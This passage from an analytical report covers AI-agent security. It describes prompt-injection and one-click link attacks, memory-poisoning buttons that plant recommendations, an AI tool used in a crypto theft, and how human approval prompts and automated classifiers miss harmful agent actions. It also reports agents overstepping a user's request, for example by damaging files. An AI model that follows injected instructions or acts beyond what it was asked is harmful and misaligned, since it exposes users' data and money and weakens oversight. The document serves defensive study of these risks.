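The AI weakness is harder to identify. In the first row, the fault was in the rights Binance gave the tool, and an ordinary administration program with those rights would have been just as dangerous. This still counts as an AI weakness because an agent's permissions are part of the system, but a better model wouldn't fix it. In the last row, the password could have been in any program's files, so calling the theft an AI incident would be misleading.

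### Did the attackers need the AI tool?

Segal considers the internal AI tool the only new element in the theft. The attackers' other methods were a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused login details and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he told The Jerusalem Post. He said many experts have asked what attackers can do with AI, but few have asked what attackers can do with the AI tools their victims already use. He called this the first large incident in the public record where that question comes up.

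The attackers may not have needed the AI tool, even if it was new. They already controlled a computer inside the company, and intruders have long moved from one office computer to the next with stolen passwords and ordinary network access. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security told ITPro it was "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transfer, and he criticised Binance for failing to separate its systems. If the second engineer's computer could already reach those of the wallet team, the tool may only have saved the attackers some time. But Salsi is reasoning from the outcome and doesn't claim to know how Binance's network was arranged.

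The dates are weak evidence on the other side. The second engineer downloaded the malware in September, but the attackers didn't take over the next two computers until 20 October, three to seven weeks later. The delay may mean that something stood in their way. But careful intruders often wait, and these attackers waited another nine days before they stole anything.

Two checks would settle the question. Binance could compare the tool's activity log for 20 October with what the engineer's own account could do. It could also have a test team start from a copy of the same computer, with the AI tool switched off, and try to reach the other two. If the team reached them easily, the tool wasn't necessary. The independent reviewers could publish the result of either check without naming the tool or revealing how to repeat the attack.

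There is a separate dispute about whether the attackers had AI of their own. In The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), published four days before Binance's report, Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi saw no sign of AI in the attack. He noted that no secret keys had leaked, because Binance's own systems had authorised the withdrawals. Binance's report later revealed that an AI tool had played a part, but his explanation of the final step still holds. Once the attackers could use the authorising service, they did not need AI to empty the wallets.

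Zhao, by contrast, said in late November that the attackers had used AI to speed up their analysis of Binance's systems. The National's article gives no evidence for this. He and Segal could both be right, because AI can speed up work that people can do without it. But the attackers' use of AI wouldn't show whether Binance's own AI had a weakness.

The theft was probably a combined attack, but only in the weaker sense. Binance says the attackers used the tool to gain control of two computers, so the tool presumably made the attack easier. Nothing published so far shows that they would have failed without it.

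### Attacks that need only one click

An attacker can sometimes use someone else's assistant without taking over their computer. Some assistants accept links that open a conversation with a request already filled in, so that people can share useful prompts. If the assistant acts on the request as soon as the page opens, anyone who writes such a link and gets a user to open it can give that user's assistant instructions under the user's login.

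In January 2026 the security company Varonis described a flaw of this kind in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, and named it Reprompt. In the researchers' demonstration, one click on a link let an outsider extract personal information from the victim's Copilot session, even after the victim closed the chat. Copilot's safeguard against leaking data covered only the first request. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses.

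Reprompt passes the removal test much more clearly than the Binance theft does. Without the click, the outsider's request would not have reached Copilot, and if Copilot had applied its safeguard to every request, the click would have done little harm. EchoLeak, the flaw in the business version of Copilot, needed no mistake from the employee.

Calling the click a weakness is a little unfair, because phishing training teaches people to check where a link leads, and this one led to Microsoft's real website. Better training would therefore help less than changing the assistant. An assistant can show the user any text that arrives through a link and wait for the user to send it. It can also treat that text with as much suspicion as a stranger's email.

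The effects of a click can last much longer if the assistant has a memory, meaning notes it keeps from one conversation to the next. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a practice they called AI recommendation poisoning. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with the visitor's AI assistant. The researchers found buttons whose links also contained instructions for the assistant to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days they collected more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

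These were ordinary businesses looking for customers. The visitor wanted a summary and got one, so had little reason to suspect anything. But the click also gave the company access to the assistant. Weeks later the assistant might favour the company when asked, say, which investment service to use, and the visitor would take this for a neutral opinion.

Microsoft's figures count attempts, not how often an assistant stored the instruction or how often a stored instruction changed a later answer. Microsoft said it had added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier. Users can also review an assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but they would first have to know there was something to look for.

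A planted memory could also survive a clean-up like the one Binance carried out in June. Assistants generally store memories with the user's account rather than on the computer, so a security team could replace the computer and change the password but still leave the attacker's instruction in place.

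## How well do people work as the safeguard on an AI agent?

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, showed a permission prompt by default before it ran most commands or changed a file. Users know what they asked for, so a prompt lets them refuse a step that doesn't fit, whether the agent has misunderstood the task, is doing more than they wanted or is following an attacker's instructions.

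Human approval matters most when earlier defences have failed. Once a prompt injection has taken control of an agent, the permission prompt may be the only thing stopping the attacker from reaching the company's files. Its effectiveness depends on the conditional miss rate, which here is the share of harmful actions that people approve. Researchers measured this rate, or something close to it, several times in 2026, and people mostly did badly.

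### What a person needs in order to refuse

A person acting as the safeguard on an AI agent can stop an attack only if they see what the agent is about to do, understand what it will lead to, and have time to think about it.

A permission prompt usually shows only the next step, which may look harmless without the steps before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. To refuse, the user would need to know where the file's contents came from and remember the restriction they set at the start. An agent can also carry out a different action from the one a person approved.

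Even a complete description of a step doesn't help someone who can't tell what the step does. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that coding agents show the command they are about to run, but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains. Commands can also be hard to read. When the researchers gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, simple file tasks, its longest command was 330 characters long.

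People have little time to review each request because agents make so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of a project. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, quote a practitioner who felt that the frequent requests defeated the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

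### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic published the largest of these tests in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

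The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through only six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, or they may not have recognised the danger. Showing fewer prompts would probably help, but these figures suggest that human approval would still be a weak safeguard.

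There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the automated check comparing well with people. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Someone looking after their own company's database would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

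The study also doesn't report how often testers refused or auto mode blocked harmless commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, real users would have to refuse dangerous commands several times as often as these testers did for manual approval to stop even half of them.

### What people do at work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure was 93% in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, so they evidently do object when they have a whole proposal to consider. But plans also give them more to disagree with, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't show how many bad commands they approve.

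Many users turn off some or all of the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some of these commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

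Practitioners describe much the same behaviour. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use agents for software work, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they say. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

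In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Colleagues can check code again later because it stays in the project, but a command that sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace there. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. Knowing about incidents may not be the cause, since heavy users probably hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

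Some evidence suggests that reviewers relax over time even when they are judging finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compares how often the same people, as they gained experience, approved code from different agents. For three agents, approval rates rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points on average. The similarity suggests that the reviewers changed, although all three agents could have improved at once. The paper describes this comparison as underpowered.

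Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Only 21 involved prompt injection. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was too uninformative for a sound decision (some reports had both problems). Faults in the model (168 reports) and in the software around it (218) were more common.

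Public reports can't show how often agents do damage, because people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong. They do show what a user risks by approving an agent's action. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved permanent loss.

### Do better prompts help?

If people approve harmful actions because they can't see the consequences, a better prompt should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, split into four groups of 20 that each saw a different prompt design. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken the user's instructions.

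| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

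In the invoice example, the last design would show the user that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices and was about to send it to the auditor. It would display the user's original restriction on the same screen and leave the user to compare the two.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts seemed to reduce harmful approvals further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could be chance (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). Rearranging did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers with either of the two fullest designs approved 7 of 30 such requests.

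With the better designs, people took about twice as long over each decision as with the short description, and they refused slightly more legitimate requests. The extra time is manageable for 12 decisions, but someone who faces hundreds a day may stop reading the longer prompt.

People could also decide in advance what an agent may do, when nobody is hurrying them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

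One group approved or refused every action, and blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. Another group decided only on the actions that a language model referred to them, and blocked 54%. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%. After adjustment, the rule-setters' blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule-setters and the group with the language model was less certain. All three designs let most of the required actions through.

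The rules failed mainly because people left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two unrequested actions and no required ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

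Yan's seven actions were not attacks, and some were arguably helpful. For example, 30 of the 34 people who judged every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Neither experiment had real consequences for the participants.

People refused harmful requests far more often in these two experiments than in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that such requests were more common. They made up half of all requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and seven of 18 in Yan's, while Anthropic's test had only one per session. Harmful requests are even rarer at work. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, so their prompt might help less in an office than in their experiment.

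YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, relies less on the person noticing a bad command in advance. It holds an agent's file changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it, and the user reviews the resulting changes at the end. The system still asks the user before actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command damaged files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, but YoloFS still held the changes for the user to review. On 112 ordinary tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed 0.4 user decisions per task instead of 0.9. Of the designs here, YoloFS did the least harm to legitimate work. But software answered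 the prompts in these tests, so they don't show whether a real user would have noticed the damage in the three tasks where the agent didn't reverse it. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't reverse other actions, such as a payment.

### Should an automated check replace the person?

Anthropic favors auto mode for routine work and made it the default in most Claude Code plans in August 2026. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

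Auto mode sends risky actions to a second model, a classifier, instead of to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives what the user wrote and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway the classifier towards approval. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so a prompt injection in them can't reach it directly. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.

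In tests that Anthropic published in March, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, but it also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Unlike the user, the classifier has to infer what a request was meant to allow. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

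Later results look better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with invented examples, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, looking only at those its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

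Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's check works, because the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time under OpenAI's own automated review.

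Anthropic says auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. But it gives results for manual approval only in the study of 1,053 testers and the comparison of flagged sessions. The attack tests measured only how well the check works, so they don't show how well a person would have done against the same attacks.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than having users constantly click to approve actions. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it, and wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubts that any such check could recognise a malicious software package if the agent were following a project's normal-looking instructions to use it. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.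 Yan cites some independent evidence of misses from AmPermBench, a test in which automated permission systems overlooked some actions that went too far when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

An automated check could also predict what the user would decide instead of applying general rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant should share in various situations, and built a model that predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which means it got about one in seven wrong. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. The 205 participants were judging hypothetical scenarios, but a system that learned from users who approve 97% of requests might learn to do the same.

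Even where no law requires human oversight, people are still involved in the decision when a check is automated. Wu, Wermke and colleagues argue that people's role shifts towards deciding what to delegate, when to step in and what to check. Someone has to tell auto mode which websites and storage services the company trusts, and a mistake there could let an agent send confidential files to the wrong place. Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, but users can switch to another mode, and many have already shown that they will turn checks off.

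Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it said that auto mode could be a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. This is consistent with the August results, which suggest that few people review that carefully. Someone who looks closely at one important change a week may do much better than the testers did, and the 39% of rejected plans is slight evidence for this.

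People also decide the cases that the check can't settle. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. Users may then approve actions they didn't request, as participants did in Yan's experiment. The language model there correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, and they approved 46% of them. Auto mode's users will see far fewer prompts than before, which may make them more attentive. But if most of those prompts are false alarms, users may learn to approve them too. Anthropic has published no figures on what users decide.

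## Why can't the two risks be measured separately and multiplied?

Suppose a company has tested both its AI assistant and its staff, and knows the assistant's attack success rate and the share of staff who fell for a phishing simulation. Multiplying the two percentages can easily give a figure several times too low for the chance that both fail in a combined attack, because the staff percentage measures how people respond to simulated phishing rather than to the combined attack.

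If an attack has to get past an AI system and then past a person, the chance of a loss is:

P(loss) = P(AI compromised) × P(person misses it | AI compromised)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the conditional miss rate. The formula is always true for such an attack. The person's general failure rate can replace the last term only if the two failures are independent, meaning that a failure by the AI doesn't change how likely the person is to fail.

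The general failure rate would also have to be measured on the same task. A phishing simulation tests how the clerk in the invoice case handles emails from outside, not payments prepared by the office's own assistant, so its result could be too high or too low. For example, a clerk who clicks on every fake parcel notice but always phones suppliers about new bank details would do badly in the simulation but have a conditional miss rate close to zero.

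### The invoice in numbers

Suppose hidden text in an invoice takes control of the assistant 2% of the time, and 10% of accounts staff fail a phishing simulation. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.2%, or one loss for every 500 doctored invoices.

The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If the clerk missed bad payments at that rate, the thief would succeed with 1.7% of the invoices.

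The thief can also try more than once. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one loss in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^100. The table also includes two miss rates from Hossain and colleagues' experiment with different permission prompts.

| Conditional miss rate | Source of the rate | Loss per attempt | At least one loss in 100 attempts |
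|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The assumed phishing result | 0.2% | 18% |
| 24.2% | Hossain and colleagues, most helpful prompt | 0.5% | 38% |
| 55.0% | Hossain and colleagues, short description only | 1.1% | 67% |
| 86.4% | Anthropic's testers | 1.7% | 82% |

A clerk handling the company's own money may be much more careful than a hired tester, so the bottom row isn't an estimate for a real accounts office. The table shows only how much the answer depends on a number that neither of the company's tests measures.

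The last column is also rough because real attempts are rarely independent. A clerk who catches one doctored invoice will probably warn colleagues, which makes later attempts harder. But an attack success rate of 2% might mean that one hidden text in 50 works every time and the others never do. A thief who found the text that works could send it repeatedly, and then only the clerk could stop the theft.

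### Why the failures tend to coincide

Researchers met this problem in medicine long before AI agents existed. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed breast screening in which software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a specialist then decides whether to recall the patient. They wanted to estimate the chance that the specialist and software together would miss a cancer. Plenty of data existed on how specialists perform without the software, but they concluded that an analyst couldn't safely combine that data with the software's own miss rate.

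One reason is that some cases are hard for both the person and the AI. A faint tumour, for example, may escape both the specialist and the software, even if neither knows what the other has found. The chance that both miss is then the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates across cases, which is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both.

The same could happen with invoices. Suppose nine in ten doctored invoices are crude, one in ten is skilful, and the failure rates are as follows (all figures are assumed).

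| Type of invoice | Share of invoices | Assistant fails | Clerk misses it | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Skilful | 10% | 11% | 55% | 6.05% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.65% |

The assistant and the clerk don't influence each other in this example, and their average failure rates are still 2% and 10%. They both fail on the same invoice 0.65% of the time, more than three times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying the averages. The clerk misses 32.5% of the invoices that fool the assistant, because most of those are the skilful ones.

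Strigini and colleagues' other reason is that the software may change how the specialist works. A specialist might look less closely at areas the software hasn't marked, though the makers warn users against this. The clerk's position is worse because a compromised assistant also writes the note the clerk reads before deciding.

They therefore proposed a formula that separates the person's failures according to what the machine did:

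P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(person fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

For the invoice, the second half is the combined attack. The first half covers frauds in which the assistant behaves correctly but the thief still fools the clerk, perhaps with an ordinary email. Phishing simulations are more relevant to those frauds. The first half could even be larger than the second, because under these assumptions the assistant resists 98% of attempts.

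Dependence can also help the defender. Strigini and colleagues point out that software that is especially good at finding the cancers specialists tend to miss could be very useful, even if it did much worse on most other cancers. Similarly, a company that picks the AI tool with the best overall score could overlook one that complements its staff better.

### What two separate scores can establish

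Two separate scores still limit what the combined risk can be. If two events have probabilities a and b, and nothing is known about how they are related, the chance that both happen is at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most min(a, b). *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives these standard bounds.

The upper bound holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower bound is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, because then the events must sometimes overlap. If a machine fails 70% of the time and a person fails 60% of the time, they must fail together at least 30% of the time.

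If the assistant fails 2% of the time and the clerk fails 10%, the chance that both fail is between 0 and 2%. If the analyst is confident that one failure doesn't make the other less likely, the range narrows to between 0.2% and 2%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.2%, which is then the most optimistic estimate in the range.

A correlation coefficient, the usual measure of how strongly two things go together, can be misleading here. Its range is −1 to +1, but for two events it can reach +1 only if they are equally likely. Ferson and colleagues' formula gives a maximum correlation of 0.43 between a 2% event and a 10% event. An analyst might read 0.43 as a moderate correlation, but here it would mean that the clerk missed every payment a compromised assistant prepared.

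The bounds assume that both scores describe the same occasions. A 10% failure rate on fake parcel notices doesn't meet that condition, so strictly the company has no value for b. It can still rely on the 2% ceiling, because this kind of loss can't happen unless the assistant is compromised.

### Dependence in Anthropic's counts

In Anthropic's study, an automated check and a human tester each judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so the results can be tested directly for dependence. Anthropic published the counts but not the calculation that follows, and some of the cells come from subtraction.

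| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check missed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the misses were independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands (116 × 910 ÷ 1,053). They missed 110. The difference looks small because testers missed so many commands that dependence could raise the overlap only slightly, to at most 116.

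The effect is clearer in the commands that testers caught. They refused 13.6% of commands overall, so if their refusals were independent of the check's results, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed. They caught only six, which made them less than half as useful as a backup.

A chi-squared test compares such counts with what chance would produce. By that test, a gap this large would appear only about 0.5% of the time if there were no dependence. But the test treats the 1,053 results as unrelated. Anthropic doesn't list the commands, and if many testers saw the same few, the evidence for dependence is weaker than the test result suggests.

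These counts don't measure how often people miss the actions of a compromised AI. The check and the testers were both reviewers, and nobody had attacked either, so the overlap is in what two safeguards missed. The counts also don't explain the overlap, which may exist because a few commands looked harmless to everyone.

### How nuclear engineers allow for dependence

Analysts of nuclear power plants often have to estimate the chance of a second mistake after a first. The *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which lets them do this without measuring every combination. The analyst starts with a base error N, the chance that an operator gets a task wrong when nothing has gone wrong before it. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence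 by judging, for example, how closely the two tasks are related and how soon one follows the other. Each level has a formula for the chance of a second mistake given the first.

The table applies the formulas to a base error of 10%, and then to the invoice with its assumed attack success rate of 2%.

| Dependence | Conditional error | Result for N = 0.1 | Loss per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 0.20% |
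| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 0.29% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 0.46% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 1.10% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2.00% |

Each formula is a weighted average of the base error rate and certain failure, with certain failure weighted 5% at low dependence, 14.3% at moderate and 50% at high. Dependence therefore matters most for people who are normally reliable. An operator who errs once in 1,000 times has a conditional error rate of 5.1% at low dependence, about 50 times the base rate.

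*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook documented no technical basis for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available. But analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park propose estimating the weight from counts instead. If the first task failed w times, both tasks failed m times and the base error is k, the weight is (m − wk) ÷ (w(1 − k)). They tried this with students operating a simulated reactor and got weights from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of tasks. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and both tasks failed in only one or two of them, so the individual weights are very uncertain. In their preliminary analysis, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two tasks used different parts of the control display. That fits the common-sense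 view that a clerk should check new bank details outside the assistant's window.

Applying the same formula to Anthropic's counts, with the testers' overall miss rate as the base error, gives a weight of about 62%, a little above THERP's "high". But the result depends on the six commands that only testers caught, and anything from about 20% to just over 80% is plausible. THERP is also a method for mistakes by plant operators, and its formulas don't include an attacker.

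For the invoice, the formulas mainly show how far the simple product could be off. They can't correct a base error measured on the wrong task. Getting from 10% to the 86.4% seen among Anthropic's testers would take a weight of about 85%, but this doesn't show that dependence is that strong, because the testers may have found dangerous commands much harder to judge than staff find fake emails.

### An attacker picks the worst combination

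Suppose a company lists 20 weaknesses in its assistant and 15 work situations in which staff rely on it, such as approving a payment at the end of a busy month. Pairing each weakness with each situation gives 300 pairs. Suppose 299 of these pairs each lead to a loss in 0.1% of attempts, and the remaining pair leads to a loss in 20%.

The average over all pairs is 0.17%. If attacks fell on the pairs at random, as equipment failures more or less do, 100 attacks would have about a 15% chance of causing at least one loss. An attacker who knew the worst pair would have an 89% chance of success within ten attempts, so the company's average, though accurate, would be almost useless for estimating the risk from that attacker.

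Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain that methods designed for accidents do badly with attacks because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can study a city's defences first. The chance of each attack then depends on what the attacker has learned, which the defender may not know.

In their example, a terrorist can attempt either plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Without any defense, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks like the better choice for the terrorist, so a conventional analysis recommends spending the whole budget on defending against it.

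But suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the terrorist switches to A. Defending heavily against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender's original percentages were right, but the defender didn't account for what the terrorist could learn.

Attackers can also choose when to attack. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough, so "the probability that an attack succeeds" depends partly on the attacker's patience. A thief might hold back a doctored invoice until the experienced clerk is on holiday. The relevant attack success rate and clerk's miss rate would then both be the rates for that week, not for an average week.

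This argument can overestimate what attackers know. An outsider who buys the same assistant can practice on it in private, but can't easily practice on the clerk, and every failed attempt could alert the company. Many criminals also send the same message to thousands of companies. An average rate is a fairly good guide to the risk from them, but a poor one for attackers like those who robbed Binance in October 2026, who had learned from an earlier infection which engineers worked on its wallets.

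US agencies have used a similar formula, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that the limitations of such methods can make them worse at directing money to where it reduces risk most. Brown and Cox fault the formula, among other things, for ignoring dependence between its three factors. A company that multiplies its two test scores makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

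### The cost of testing every pair

Measuring the conditional miss rate for each of the 300 pairs instead would take about 137,000 trials, if each rate were 5% and had to be estimated to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of trials needed per pair is roughly 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the rate and d is the margin, which gives 456.

Each of those trials needs an AI that has already been compromised. If testers used real attacks that work 2% of the time, they would need about 22,800 attempts to get 456 compromises for a single pair. Researchers therefore make sure the attack works. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the planted attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time with GPT-4o, so nearly every participant faced a compromised agent.

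The main obstacle may be finding suitable participants rather than paying them. Li and colleagues gave each participant three scenarios in about 40 minutes, at €9 an hour. At that rate, 137,000 trials would cost roughly €270,000 in participant payments, which a large company could afford. But the participants would be strangers who don't know the company's suppliers, systems or habits. If a company with 500 employees used its own staff, each would have to complete about 274 trials, and they would soon expect an attack in every one.

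Spacing the fake attacks out among normal work would make people less suspicious, but the testing would take far longer. Strigini and colleagues noted the same problem in breast screening. Fewer than 1% of the people screened have cancer, so researchers include a much higher proportion of cancer cases in a trial to keep it reasonably short, which may change how the specialists behave. Anthropic used only one dangerous command per session. At that rate, its study of 1,053 people would have covered two of the 300 pairs.

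A company can run far fewer trials if it accepts less precision. A margin of five percentage points needs only about 73 trials per pair, or 22,000 in all. Even then, a 95% confidence level means that about 15 of the 300 estimates would be further from the truth than the stated margin. Some of the pairs that looked worst would do so only by chance, and the truly worst pair might look ordinary.

It could also test a few situations and assume that the rest are similar, but Li and colleagues' results make that risky. They compared a notice at the start of the session with alerts that interrupted participants when the agent's output was suspicious. Overall, 8.6% of people noticed something unusual with the notice and 25% did with the alerts. The benefit varied widely between tasks.

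| Task given to the agent | Noticed something, notice only | Noticed something, interrupting alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing travel | 7.9% | 15% |

The researchers attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. People can fairly quickly compare a letter or a search result with what they expected, but verifying an itinerary or the authenticity of an email takes longer. A company that tested its alerts only on web searches would greatly overestimate how well they work for email. The exact percentages are uncertain because the groups were small, with only 60 people in total for the interrupting alerts. The percentages also count everyone who noticed something odd, some of whom may not have stopped the attack.

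### Results go out of date

A company that tested all 300 pairs would have to repeat the tests fairly soon. Anthropic's comparison of automated checks, published in August 2026, covered the versions available three weeks earlier. Anthropic warned in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its check the previous week, which could change the results.

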